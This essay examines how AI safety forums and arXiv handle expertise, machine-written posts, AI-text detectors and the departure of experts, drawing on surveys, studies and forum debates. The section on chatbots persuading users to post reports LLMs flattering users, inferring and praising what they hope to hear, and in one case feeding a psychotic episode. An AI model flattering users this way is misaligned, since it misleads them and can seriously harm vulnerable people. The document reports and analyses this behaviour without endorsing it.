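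The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. Respondents estimated when most members of an expert panel would agree that AI could outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at a reasonable cost. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. Many leading figures in AI safety expect something similar in the early 2030s. A layperson who wants to follow the experts must decide which of these groups to trust, and that choice can change the expected date by more than a decade.

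The same survey asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median answer was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the general public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. With more than seven months of the year left, all three groups had probably guessed too low, and the experts had done little better than the public. One question is too few to rank anyone, but a few dozen like it would start to give a layperson the kind of record that Goldman had in mind.

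Most well-known people in AI don't provide a track record. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that few of them make specific predictions, and that those who do seldom update them. It prefers to follow less famous forecasters with better records. Even their forecasts can be hard to learn from. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* shows that during 2025 only one of the forecasters it tracked moved towards an earlier date for human-level AI. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier. They may have responded separately to the same progress in AI, or they may have been reading one another. If they were reading one another, their agreement is much weaker evidence, for the reason Goldman gave about the guru's followers.

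### "Expert" as a way to shut people out

Because there is so little agreement on who the experts are, some people would rather drop the label. A small group that decides who counts as an expert can use the label to dismiss critics without answering them. Goldman mentions a related worry among feminist philosophers, that a community that excludes certain viewpoints may miss relevant evidence or fail to see why it matters. In AI safety, the people most likely to have read the alignment literature are those who already found it convincing. Forum members who listen only to this group will hear few objections to its shared assumptions.

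Mizrahi argues more generally, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, that expert opinion deserves less weight than it gets, because experts making judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be right than novices and are vulnerable to much the same biases. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* reports that experts' predictions are more accurate than novices', but that experts also claim more precision, so the two groups are often about equally overconfident. On either account, an expert's certainty about the long-term future of AI is a poor reason to dismiss other people's views.

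Outsiders do sometimes catch mistakes that specialists miss. When the Forecasting Research Institute announced its panel on the EA Forum in *Introducing LEAP*, forum members noticed that its report had presented one result incorrectly. The survey question had asked people to predict other people's judgements, but the report's description of the result didn't reflect that. A pseudonymous member called titotal raised the mistake with the institute and published a full explanation. The institute revised both the report and the post, according to the comments under the post. If only forecasting specialists had been allowed to comment, the error might have remained.

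Defenders of expertise can accept all of this, because recognising experts doesn't have to mean obeying them. A reader with 200 new comments and time to check five can use expertise to decide which five to check, and still reject what an expert says after checking it. The institute changed its report because titotal's explanation was correct, which its staff could confirm by rereading their own question. Most disputes about AI risk take far longer to check, and fewer people can check them, so readers need some way to choose where to start.

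Removing the signs of expertise would not make readers judge every comment on its merits. In the experiment by Sah and colleagues, people who had no information about accuracy followed whoever sounded sure. A forum that hid its members' backgrounds to be fair would probably shift some influence from experts to its most confident members, who may be no more open to outside criticism than the experts are.

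## How machine-written posts remove the evidence of effort

Readers who couldn't judge an argument or recognise its author used to be able to tell roughly how much work went into it from the writing. A clear, well-organised essay of 2,000 words might take ten hours to write, and few people will spend ten hours on an idea they have barely thought about. An LLM takes a minute to produce an essay that looks much the same.

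### Why effort used to be informative

A costly signal indicates quality because it is harder for unqualified people to produce. The economist Michael Spence developed the idea in 1973, and researchers have since applied it mostly to education. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) applies it to writing.

Suppose an author thinks that being taken seriously on a forum is worth 20 hours of work. Someone who knows the subject can write a convincing post in ten hours. Someone who doesn't would need 40, most of them spent learning enough to sound convincing. Only the first person will bother, so readers who see a convincing post can infer that its author probably knows the subject. The inference holds as long as

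cost to the qualified < value of being taken seriously < cost to the unqualified

If an LLM lets both people write a convincing post in half an hour, both will post, and readers can no longer tell them apart by style. Style works as a signal only when one person needs more time than the other, so making everyone spend an extra hour would not restore the signal.

The time it took to write a post also limited how much anyone could publish. At ten hours a post, a person working full-time could publish about four a week. Reading one takes perhaps eight minutes, so a reader who tried an unknown author's work risked far less time than the author had spent. A member commenting on *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, the site's announcement of its March 2026 rules, calls writing something yourself a "proof-of-work", a computing term for evidence that a computer has done the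 processing a task requires.

Readers could once reject a lot of poor work at a glance because it showed little effort. Effort was never a perfect guide to quality, since cranks wrote long manifestos by hand and some people with good ideas write badly.

### Readers pay for the sorting

Suppose a forum gets ten good posts and ten bad ones a day. A good post takes ten minutes to read. A reader can reject a bad post in 30 seconds if it is badly written, but needs the full ten minutes to find out that a fluent one has nothing in it.

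| | Bad posts look bad | Bad posts look good | Bad posts look good, and there are four times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good posts a day | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Bad posts a day | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Minutes spent per good post found | 10.5 | 20 | 50 |
| Good posts found in an hour | about 6 | 3 | about 1 |

All three columns contain the same good posts, but a reader with an hour finds only a fifth as many of them in the last column as in the first. The EA Forum's moderators report seeing many posts like those in the last two columns. These posts look worth reading but contain at most a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas, surrounded by repetition.

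In late 2025 a LessWrong member argued that drafting with AI was becoming normal everywhere and that the site should accept it. An administrator replied with links to 12 posts from the previous 12 hours that the administrator considered obviously machine-written, and said there had been others. Moderators were spending five to 15 minutes a day skimming and rejecting such posts, or about 25 to 75 seconds each for a dozen posts. The administrator invited the member to read all 12 and work out which had any merit. The administrator expected "a pretty quick collapse of the platform" if readers had to judge every such post by its ideas.

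A daily reader of the EA Forum made a similar complaint in 2026. The forum's list of all posts showed perhaps 15 to 20 new ones a day, mostly from new accounts and with a single upvote. The reader wanted to give newcomers a chance, but found that long, complicated posts from new accounts were usually machine-written. Just reading the titles was tiring enough to make the reader want to leave. The forum already labelled many of these posts as machine-written, but people had to open a post to see the label.

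Both counts rest on one person's judgement of what is machine-written, and neither shows that all the posts were worthless. One EA Forum member skimmed three of the posts, including one that proposed a way to direct resources to widows, and couldn't see why anyone would want to remove them. Another member thought the posts did little harm, because a post that is hard to assess gets little karma and soon drops out of sight. That protects people who read only the top of the page, but not those who read new posts and cast the first votes, and a forum needs these early readers to find good newcomers.

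Genuine newcomers probably lose the most. If most long posts from new accounts are empty, a busy reader will sensibly skip them all, including the few that someone spent a week on.

### How a chatbot persuades someone to post

Some people who submit machine-written posts believe they have made a discovery because a chatbot told them so. Developers first train an LLM to predict how text will continue, and it becomes very good at inferring things about a writer from small clues. They then train it on people's ratings of its replies. In mathematics they can reward correct answers, but on vaguer questions they mostly reward whatever people like. The LLM can therefore detect what a particular user hopes to hear and say it.

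A user can get praise from a chatbot without asking for it. If someone writes like a researcher close to a breakthrough, the chatbot tends to reply like the assistant to a brilliant researcher in a film. This encourages the user to make a bolder claim, and the chatbot builds on it. One person who had been "playing around" with the idea that a chatbot was conscious later recognised that their leading questions had shaped its answers. The conversations ended in a psychotic episode that lasted about a week and a half, although the person had no history of mental illness. Most cases are much milder and end with a theory of physics or a plan for aligning AI.

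A chatbot's praise for a theory is nearly worthless as evidence, because the chatbot praises almost everyone's. Suppose one amateur theory in 20 has merit, and a chatbot calls 95 per cent of the good ones and 90 per cent of the bad ones promising. Its approval raises the chance that a theory is good from 5 per cent to only 5.3 per cent. Asking the chatbot to be brutally honest doesn't help if it then criticises every theory, because that doesn't distinguish the good ones from the bad ones either.

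The chatbot can also write up the theory and suggest where to send it. LessWrong is apparently a common suggestion, and its moderators have to delete many posts of this kind. The site's staff commissioned a guide that advises people in this position to write out the idea in a few sentences, without AI help, and show it to other people. One reader replied that the guide had saved their life. Another member suggested the stricter test of using the supposed discovery to win money in a prediction market. Winning consistently would be a costly signal in Spence's sense, because people whose theories are wrong can't easily do it.

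Moderators who reject these posts in under a minute can't explain what is wrong with each theory. An EA Forum member objected that someone who still believes in an idea and doesn't know why others rejected it may waste years on it. But an explanation might take an expert an hour, and the author can have a chatbot write a reply in seconds.

### Evidence from job applications and science

Galdin and Silbert measured what happened to job proposals as a signal of effort when writing became easy. On Freelancer.com, people compete for small coding jobs by sending a price and a short proposal. The researchers used an LLM to score proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely each one addressed the specific job, and used click records to estimate how long each took to write.

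Before ChatGPT, the average proposal was only 89 words long and took about 88 seconds, but even that little effort was informative. Proposals that took longer tended to score higher, and workers who made more effort were more likely to complete the job. Employers seemed to know this. Raising a proposal's score by one standard deviation improved the worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by about $26, when most prices were between $30 and $250.

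By spring 2024 the average score had risen from 5.2 to 7.5, while the average time had fallen to 65 seconds. A higher score was now worth only about $15 to a worker, and it no longer predicted whether the job would be completed. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those with higher scores had taken less effort.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market without any written signal. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Other visible facts about workers, such as their ratings on the site, could not replace the proposals because they explained only about 3 per cent of the differences in ability. Employers were still better off, by less than 1 per cent, because they also paid lower wages, but forum readers have no similar saving to offset worse posts.

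Scientific papers show a similar change. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million papers posted between 2018 and June 2024 on three archives that host papers before peer review. Software estimated from the wording of each paper's summary whether an LLM had helped to write it. On arXiv, which covers physics, mathematics and computer science, researchers who had started using LLMs posted 36 per cent more papers than similar researchers who had not. On SSRN, which covers the social sciences, they posted 60 per cent more.

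Among papers written without LLMs, those with longer sentences and words were more likely to have been accepted by a journal or conference. Among LLM-assisted papers, those with more complex writing were less likely to have been accepted. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. Readers who took complex prose as a good sign would therefore have misjudged the LLM-assisted papers.

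The study can't show that LLMs caused the reversal. Its software almost certainly missed authors who heavily rewrote the machine's text, so the papers it caught may have come disproportionately from careless people. The LLMs of that time were also much weaker than today's. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors who can no longer judge a paper by its writing may rely on the author's reputation and university instead, which would hurt unknown authors with good work. Forum readers may likewise rely on familiar names.

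LLMs can also deprive newcomers of practice. Zhou, Cho and Terveen (2025), in *LLMs in Wikipedia*, interviewed 16 Wikipedia editors who had used LLMs. Newcomers traditionally learned the site's standards by starting with small tasks. With an LLM they could write whole passages at once, but they had to judge whether the text met standards they had not yet learned, and other editors often rejected it. Experienced editors knew what to fix, so their LLM-assisted work was better received. Sixteen interviews are too few to establish how common this is, but LessWrong has a similar problem, because newcomers can now post without doing the reading or the writing themselves.

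### What the forums and arXiv did

LessWrong's first detailed rules on machine-written text, *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, date from March 2025. First-time authors could not submit any such text. Established members could use an LLM if they added significant value, vouched for the result and avoided the usual style of an AI assistant. As a rough guide, they were to spend at least a minute on every 50 words, or 40 minutes on a 2,000-word post. This restored some of the effort that LLMs had removed from writing a post, but nobody could check whether an author had spent the time.

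The site's staff later admitted that the rule about style had amounted to a ban, which they enforced fairly consistently against newcomers but very inconsistently against everyone else. In March 2026 they replaced it with a rule that lets authors publish any amount of machine-written text if it appears in a visually distinct block that names the model. Text that an LLM has substantially edited counts as machine-written, but light editing, code and help with research do not. Software scans everything outside the blocks and rejects posts that score above a threshold. The staff lowered that threshold and began applying it to established members too.

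The staff's main argument for the blocks concerns testimony, meaning what an author believes and is prepared to defend. If a post includes "I was surprised by this result", readers want to know that someone was surprised. An LLM asked to improve a draft may add or remove a qualification without the author noticing, and a reader who asks why the author is so confident may learn that the author isn't. This argument would apply even if machine-written posts were excellent. It is also why they rejected a proposal to label posts by the percentage of AI text, since a reader of a "50 per cent" post still wouldn't know which half the author meant.

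The EA Forum at first asked authors to disclose their use of LLMs. People who had used AI only for research, or not at all, added needless disclaimers, while people who had put little effort into their posts claimed to have edited them substantially, so disclosure became another signal that was easy to fake. Since July 2026 the forum has used a commercial detector, Pangram, to label posts automatically as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. The moderators set the thresholds so that some posts with a little machine-written text are not labelled, and authors can dispute the result. Moderators can also move poor posts off the front page, but otherwise readers decide what to read.

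Authors can see the label their post is likely to get while they are drafting it. This keeps honest writers from being surprised, but it also lets anyone revise a machine-written post until the label disappears.

arXiv handed part of the sorting to other institutions. Under a rule announced in October 2025 in *Attention Authors* (2025), its computer-science section accepts review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has accepted them. Moderators had previously used their discretion. arXiv's explanation, quoted in HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications*, was that LLMs had made papers without new results especially "fast and easy to write". According to 404 Media, many of the reviews were little more than annotated bibliographies. Position papers argue for a view, as a lot of writing on AI risk does, so the rule may push some of it towards forums.

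| | LessWrong, March 2026 | EA Forum, July 2026 | arXiv, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All posts | All posts | Computer-science reviews and position papers |
| Who or what decides | Software and moderators | Software, with appeals to moderators | A journal or conference |
| Result | Rejection, unless machine-written text is in a marked block | Publication with a label | No posting until the paper is accepted |
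| Who does most of the extra work | Authors | Readers | Outside reviewers |

arXiv's rule did not stop the growth. Monthly submissions had taken eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024. They nearly doubled again in the next two, reaching 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. That month's papers generated almost 9,000 support requests. Boboris says that before AI there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, and moderators restrained the few people well above it.

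Since 1 October 2026 arXiv has allowed each person two submissions a month. Rejected papers count towards the total, so a rejection leaves fewer chances to submit that month. This burdens people with several good papers most and someone with a single bad one hardly at all, the reverse of what a signal of quality requires. The limit can reduce the moderators' workload, but it doesn't help readers identify good papers. The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) also expects large collaborations to get around it by having different co-authors submit. Avasthi (2026), a scientist, objects that the number of volunteer moderators now determines how much science gets published. Avasthi produced the essay by ranting to Claude, having it organise the complaints, and arguing with it over the draft.

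In May 2026 arXiv also clarified that authors who leave unchecked LLM output in a paper face a one-year ban. CERN Courier (2026) reports that the evidence has to be "incontrovertible", such as references to papers that don't exist or a chatbot's leftover offer to make changes. This standard protects innocent authors better than a detector score does, but it catches only careless offenders. Research-integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale.

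### When the detector is wrong

How often a detector's flags are wrong depends on whose posts it scans. Suppose it catches 95 per cent of machine-written posts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of human ones. If half of newcomers' posts are machine-written, about one in 100 of their flagged posts is human, but if 2 per cent of established members' posts are machine-written, about a third of their flagged posts are human. If the detector wrongly flagged 10 per cent of human posts, that share would rise to 84 per cent for established members. LessWrong's decision to scan everyone was fairer to newcomers, but it probably increased the share of rejections that were mistaken.

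Nobody knows the real error rates on these forums, because moderators seldom learn how a post was written. The EA Forum's moderators found the detector Pangram "remarkably accurate" when they used it. A newcomer to LessWrong ran three of their own papers, written without AI, through two other detectors, which rated them 55, 60 and 70 per cent likely to be machine-written. The newcomer's formal, carefully structured style may have caused the high scores, and LessWrong encourages careful structure. Some users of the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange said moderators had wrongly deleted their answers as AI-generated (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities*).

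Detection may also stop working. In the discussion of the 2025 policy, a LessWrong moderator said that telling whether a person had written a new submission had become much harder within a month or two, and expected that moderators would soon be unable to do it. A year later the site was relying on detection more than ever, so that forecast was at least premature. But developers keep improving their models' prose, and if detectors catch only the clumsiest text, the people penalized will mostly be those who don't know how to disguise it.

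### Writers with good reasons to use an LLM

Strict rules could do the most harm to people writing in a second language. Kusumegi and colleagues estimated that LLMs raised the output of researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions by 43 to 89 per cent, depending on the archive. For researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, the increase was 24 to 46 per cent. Some of the fluent prose that readers used to take as a sign of careful thought showed only that the writer had grown up speaking English.

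The EA Forum accepts a post that an LLM has redrafted from a non-native speaker's text if a note explains this. LessWrong's guide instead advises asking an LLM to correct only obvious errors, because readers there will forgive broken English more readily than a chatbot's style. Voters may not share this preference. One member, who relies on Claude to turn unusual thoughts into ordinary language, compared two of their comments in the same discussion. The one written with Claude had 13 upvotes, and the one written without it had one.

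Neel Nanda, who researches the inner workings of neural networks, raised a harder case when LessWrong announced its blocks. Nanda often dictates a full rough draft, gives the recording to Google's Gemini with samples of earlier writing, and edits the result. Several of Nanda's widely read posts were written with substantial help from an LLM. Nanda thought the rule as written would have required labels that made those posts look like slop, and would have broken the rule or published elsewhere. Another author was two-thirds of the way through a long series written in a similar way.

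The moderators replied that they had not been thinking of dictation and that Nanda's posts were fine. All four posts Nanda listed had scored zero on the detector. Nanda asked why authors couldn't just declare that they stood by every word. A moderator answered that people, including many with high karma, are surprisingly bad at judging this about their own posts, and that newcomers submitting slop make the same declaration every day. Critics concluded that posts were really being judged by the detector and the moderators' instincts, and that a famous researcher would get the benefit of the doubt where a newcomer would not. Scrupulous authors may also give up a useful tool while others keep using it and hide the signs.

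### Good ideas in a bad style

A machine-written post can contain a real discovery, and a moderator who rejects it for its style will miss the discovery. One EA Forum member, who works more than 60 hours a week and writes slowly, said they often had to choose between developing an idea with a chatbot and not posting it. The member had identified with the community for about six years but felt increasingly alienated from it.

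As an alternative, a LessWrong member suggested measuring effort directly by recording how long an author spends editing a draft and how many changes they make. This would help people who work hard on a text with an LLM, but the record would be easy to fake once authors knew about it, since a program could make small changes to a draft for hours.

Asking for less text may work better. Another EA Forum member wanted people to post interesting ideas in a few sentences instead of having an LLM expand them, since any reader who wanted a longer version could ask an LLM for one. A reader can reject a weak idea in a short post almost as quickly as moderators once rejected a badly written essay. Non-native speakers and busy people can manage a paragraph. Short posts help less when a claim is worth believing only because of a ten-page argument, which somebody would still have to check.

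## How experts leave when a forum gets worse

An alignment researcher tired of sorting through weak posts can talk to colleagues, join a private chat group or go to a conference. A student who has just discovered the field may have only the public forums. So if a forum gets worse, its experts have the least reason to stay, and each one who leaves makes the forum less worthwhile for the others.

### Ten experts and a growing crowd

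In a hypothetical forum, ten experts write ten comments each a month. The most patient expert leaves if experts' share of all comments falls below 5 per cent, the next leaves below 10 per cent, and so on up to the least patient, who leaves below 50 per cent. If everyone else writes 100 comments a month in total, the experts' share is exactly 50 per cent and all ten stay. The table shows what happens when the others write more.

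| | Experts left, 150 comments from others | Their share | Experts left, 200 comments from others | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10 | 40.0% | 10 | 33.3% |
| After one round of departures | 8 | 34.8% | 6 | 23.1% |
| After two | 6 | 28.6% | 4 | 16.7% |
| After three | 5 | 25.0% | 3 | 13.0% |
| After four | 5 | 25.0% | 2 | 9.1% |
| After five | 5 | 25.0% | 1 | 4.8% |
| After six | 5 | 25.0% | 0 | 0% |

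When other people post 150 comments, only two experts leave because of the crowd alone. Losing their 20 comments lowers the experts' share of comments enough that two more leave, and then a fifth. When other people post 200, four experts leave at once and the other six follow. In both cases, at least half of the experts who leave would have stayed if their colleagues had.

Experts may stay away even after the influx ends. Suppose the others go back to writing 100 comments, and experts return whenever the experts' share meets their limit. The forum that lost five experts gets three back, but the forum that lost all ten gets none, because its experts' share is zero and even the most patient expert wants 5 per cent. In the earlier model of a forum's membership, the effects of a one-month burst wore off by the fourth month, but that model assumed that veterans were no more likely to leave when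 the forum got worse.

The result depends on how patience varies among the experts. If all ten had a limit of 30 per cent, none would leave when others wrote 200 comments and all would leave at 240, so moderators would get no warning. An expert who reads only a well-ranked front page might not notice the extra comments at all. The example also leaves out newcomers who become experts. The least patient experts, who leave first, aren't necessarily the best ones.

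### Exit, voice and lemons

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to a declining firm or organisation by leaving, which he called exit, or by complaining in the hope of improving it, which he called voice. Loyalty makes them try voice for longer. Hirschman saw that the members who care most about quality would often make the most useful complaints, but may also be the first to leave if they have somewhere better to go.

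In *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017) tested part of this theory using tweets to major American airlines. People tweeted at an airline more when its flights ran late, especially in markets where it operated a large share of the flights and passengers had fewer alternatives. If forum members behave similarly, experts with many alternatives will leave without complaining much, and moderators will hear mostly from people with few.

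A second source of the idea is Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, which explains how bad used cars can drive out good ones. Sellers know how good their cars are, but buyers can't tell, so every car sells at the same price. In Akerlof's example, scaled here to dollars, cars are worth anything from nothing to $2,000 to their owners, in equal numbers at every value, and each is worth half as much again to a buyer. The average car is worth $1,000 to its owner, so buyers will pay $1,500. But at that price, owners of cars worth more than $1,500 won't sell. The average value of the rest is $750, and buyers will now pay only $1,125, so more owners withdraw. At any price *p*, the average car on offer is worth *p*/2 to its owner, and buyers will pay at most

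3/2 × *p*/2 = 3*p*/4

which is always less than *p*. Nobody sells anything, although every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

Attention on a forum plays the role that price plays in Akerlof's market. If readers can't tell which comments come from experts, they give each one about the attention that an average comment deserves. An expert who spent three hours on a correction then gets no more attention than someone who spent five minutes, and may decide not to bother again. In the worked example, experts leave because of what they have to read, but here the cause is how readers treat their work. Helping readers recognise experts would therefore solve Akerlof's problem even if the number of weak comments stayed the same. The comparison is loose, though, because people also post to clarify their own thinking or because they enjoy arguing.

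### What evaporative cooling originally meant

Forum members often call the loss of their best contributors "evaporative cooling", a phrase from Yudkowsky's *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007). Physicists can cool a gas by letting its fastest atoms escape, which carry more energy than average. Yudkowsky suggested that when a cult's prophecy fails, the members with the most doubts similarly leave, so the group becomes more fanatical on average even if nobody who stays has changed their mind. He had also seen a few people on a mailing list insult its libertarians until most of them left or stopped posting, after which the list's politics moved well to the left.

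The essay is about moderates and dissenters, whether or not they are experts, and it predicts more extreme opinions. *Social Software Sundays #2* (2010), a blog post about designing online communities, instead uses the phrase to mean that the most valuable contributors leave first, then the next most valuable, until those who remain can't tell that the group is mediocre. It adds that valued members of a small community enjoy special recognition, and that losing it as the community grows makes them leave faster.

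Confusing the two ideas can lead to the wrong remedy. Yudkowsky advised tolerating dissent and expelling someone only well after it seems justified, but a moderator who fears losing experts may want to remove weak contributors quickly. Yudkowsky accepted part of this in a footnote, where he wrote that technical mailing lists may have to exclude even kind people who don't know the subject. The decision is hard when a newcomer has read little and also rejects the field's main assumptions, because removing that person might keep an expert but lose a dissenter.

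The evidence about cults is also weaker than the essay assumes. One commenter pointed to later research on groups whose prophecies had failed, in which none of the groups responded by zealously recruiting new members and most changed their beliefs only slightly.

### Communities that lost their regulars

*Designing Sustainable Online Support*, by Introne, Erickson and colleagues, examined more than a million posts from 2009 to 2014 in 49 patient forums on the health website WebMD. Many of the larger forums had a core of regulars who knew one another and gave newcomers most of their information. These cores were small. The one in the diabetes forum, among the largest, had 25 people.

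WebMD redesigned its forums in February 2010. Members could no longer see at a glance who had written in a conversation or which posts were new to them. Regulars wrote most of the complaints. One said that keeping up now took too much time and warned that they might visit less often. Before the redesign, replies between people who had already talked to each other had risen from about 11 to 21 a week in the average forum. By 2014 they had fallen to about eight, and no forum had a core of more than ten members.

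Newcomers then posted less too, apparently because the forums looked less lively. Before the redesign, each extra hour since a forum's last activity delayed the next newcomer's first post by nearly ten minutes. WebMD had hired 41 medical experts to answer questions in some of the forums, but newcomers seemed less willing to post where they could see staff taking part.

The study supports only part of the feedback loop. A redesign started the decline, not an influx. Every forum changed at once, so there was no unchanged group to compare them with, and Introne and colleagues say they can't be certain why the regulars left. They suspect that the redesign drove some away and that others left as their lives changed. They also measured how much people wrote, which may be a poor measure of how good the writing was.

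WebMD's regulars also needed newcomers, whose questions gave them something to answer and a reason to talk to one another. Experts who like teaching may stay on a forum because new people keep arriving. Pang and colleagues report that new questions on Stack Overflow, a programming site, fell from 108,563 in November 2022 to 25,566 in December 2024 as people began asking chatbots instead, though they think AI sped up a decline that also had other causes. Experts could now leave Stack Overflow because it has too few newcomers.

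Departures don't always do harm. *Membership Turnover and Collaboration Success in Online Communities*, a study of Wikipedia, describes two views among researchers who study organisations. The more common view is that people who leave take their knowledge with them. The other is that those who leave tend to be the least useful members, so the rest are better off.

### Who still posts about AI safety

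The evidence from AI safety consists mostly of individual cases. In *sunwillrise's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that ran into 2025, sunwillrise (2024) listed ten well-known authors who had left the site or wrote much less there. Luke Muehlhauser had not been seriously active for seven years, and Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander each commented about once every three months. Others were still writing regularly, including the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes, and Neel Nanda was publishing widely read posts on LessWrong in 2026.

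A list of departures means little without knowing how many people would have left anyway. Ben Pace, a member of LessWrong's team, replied that most people don't keep blogging for ten years anywhere. If 15 per cent of a forum's writers stopped every year for reasons unrelated to its quality, only a fifth would still be writing after ten years.

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist on the list, gave reasons that had little to do with newcomers. Gwern's own website could do things that no forum allows, and Gwern now had more ideas than time and got less out of arguing. Gwern thought it would be strange if people who wrote for LessWrong in 2015 were still writing as much there, and worried more about who would replace them, because good new writers seemed scarce everywhere online.

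One of Gwern's reasons does link departures to the influx. LessWrong used to welcome almost any subject, but Gwern saw little point in submitting roughly 11 pages on cat psychology there now. A moderator replied that the staff had tried to keep the site broad, and that AI had taken over because so many people had arrived for it or become interested in it. An influx can therefore push out authors who write about other subjects even if it doesn't lower the quality of AI posts.

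The alignment researcher Alex Turner is the clearest case of someone leaving because of quality. *Announcing turntrout.com, my new digital home* says that LessWrong and parts of the community around it didn't meet Turner's standards for "discourse, truth-seeking, charity, and community health". Turner copied all 120 of their LessWrong posts to a personal site. Turner put off giving details, but a complaint about a community's culture is at least as likely to be about veterans as newcomers. sunwillrise likewise suspected that a long-standing member's blunt criticism had helped to drive authors away, though Gwern denied that it had in their own case. Turner hasn't left LessWrong completely. Their profile there says that they don't use the site much any more, but it also lists an op-ed about having worked at Google DeepMind.

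Many, perhaps most, of the researchers on an earlier specialist forum switched to LessWrong, according to *Meta IAFF vs LessWrong*. The post describes LessWrong as unusable for alignment research because the site had no way to show only the relevant posts. Better filtering might have solved this problem without any change in who was posting. The Alignment Forum later provided a separate, restricted venue.

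The EA Forum's history links LessWrong's first decline to the loss of its best-known writers. That decline is better evidence for the second half of the loop, in which departures damage the forum. Alexander left partly to write about politics, which LessWrong discouraged. None of these cases shows that an influx of newcomers drove an AI safety expert away.

### Better places to talk

Private conversation is often faster. One alignment researcher moved an argument from forum comments to private messages and estimated that the two sides came to understand each other about five times as quickly. The researcher no longer felt obliged to justify every statement for unknown readers, and the two could skip whatever they already agreed on. Another researcher thought that only private, face-to-face talks could settle disagreements on questions both people had studied for years, but still considered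 LessWrong one of the least bad alternatives and much better than X.

The researcher who preferred private messages also said that most of the forum's readers made assumptions about AI safety that the researcher didn't share, and that this lack of like-minded people was a reason to post less. This is close to what Yudkowsky meant by evaporative cooling. If machine-learning researchers with unusual views stay away for this reason, the forum's opinions will become more uniform even if the average quality of posts doesn't fall.

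Employers can also keep experts quiet, however good a forum is. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how AI companies and well-funded nonprofits increasingly do the safety research that universities might once have done. Company researchers may know a great deal that they can't discuss in public. In *Habryka's Shortform Feed*, Habryka wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and to keep those agreements secret. Habryka based the claim about Anthropic on private information.

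Laboratories publish research on their own blogs, and researchers submit papers to conferences. In both, outsiders see the finished results but fewer of the arguments that led to them. X offers a larger audience. Commenters under *Why is a significant amount of content by some rationality adjacent people only posted on X/Twitter?* noted that followers there bring in money and help people promote their other work. One added that provocative posts attract the most followers, so experts who move to X may not find better discussion there.

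### What private discussion costs

When experts leave a public forum, their old posts remain. *Membership Turnover and Collaboration Success in Online Communities* suggests that searchable archives may preserve some of a community's knowledge for later members. But outsiders can't read a private argument, so they can't learn from it, ask a question or point out a mistake that both sides have made. The Alignment Forum's founders wanted one place where leading researchers could discuss new ideas and newcomers could learn the field, according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*. If the researchers talk elsewhere, newcomers have only one another to learn from, and the field could become as hard to enter as it was in 2017.

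Chat services such as Discord keep records, but old messages are hard to find. Gwern has struggled to find them even with good search tools, because a short remark seldom contains a phrase that anyone would remember years later. Gwern also thinks people used to learn to write on forums, starting with brief comments, moving on to longer arguments and eventually writing essays, whereas on Discord they can go on writing short messages for ten years.

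Newcomers may not realise what they are missing. *Social Software Sundays #2* describes public networking events in San Francisco and a hidden set of invitation-only ones where the important work happened. People could attend the public events for years without learning that the others existed. Similarly, someone who reads only AI safety's public forums could mistake an abandoned argument for the field's current view.

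Researchers can publish summaries of their private discussions, as the researcher who preferred private messages did, but this takes time that busy people would rather spend on research. When someone suggested hiring note-takers, another member relayed the objection that anyone who understood the conversation well enough to summarise it would soon have more important work to do.

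## Entry requirements and moderation

A forum that wants to keep its experts can try to filter out weak posts before the experts see them. LessWrong's moderators began doing this in earnest three weeks after GPT-4's release. They debated the approach publicly, giving both their reasons and their doubts.

### What LessWrong changed in 2023

On 4 April 2023, *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* announced that newcomers would need some karma, probably one to ten points, before they could vote. Their comments would also stay hidden by default until a moderator approved them.

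The voting rule is meant to keep newcomers from outvoting the people who can judge an argument. In the earlier example, it would have stopped 300 newcomers from voting a flawed post above a sound one. It also prevents voting by specialists who read the site but never write there.

Before the influx, moderators had usually let weak posts through and voted them down. They then began rejecting some first submissions. They held posts about AI to a higher standard than most because there were so many. One moderator asked for about 20 hours of preparation and wanted authors to know the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal. The moderator also recommended reading Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster and Paul Christiano's response to it.

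The moderator compared LessWrong to a university and a newcomer's first post to an admissions essay, and said the post should make its main point clear in about three sentences. Fiction and long manifestos were likely to be rejected because moderators couldn't assess them quickly. People seeking help with depression faced extra scrutiny. The moderator felt bad about that, but said such requests had warped the community before and the site didn't have the resources to help everyone.

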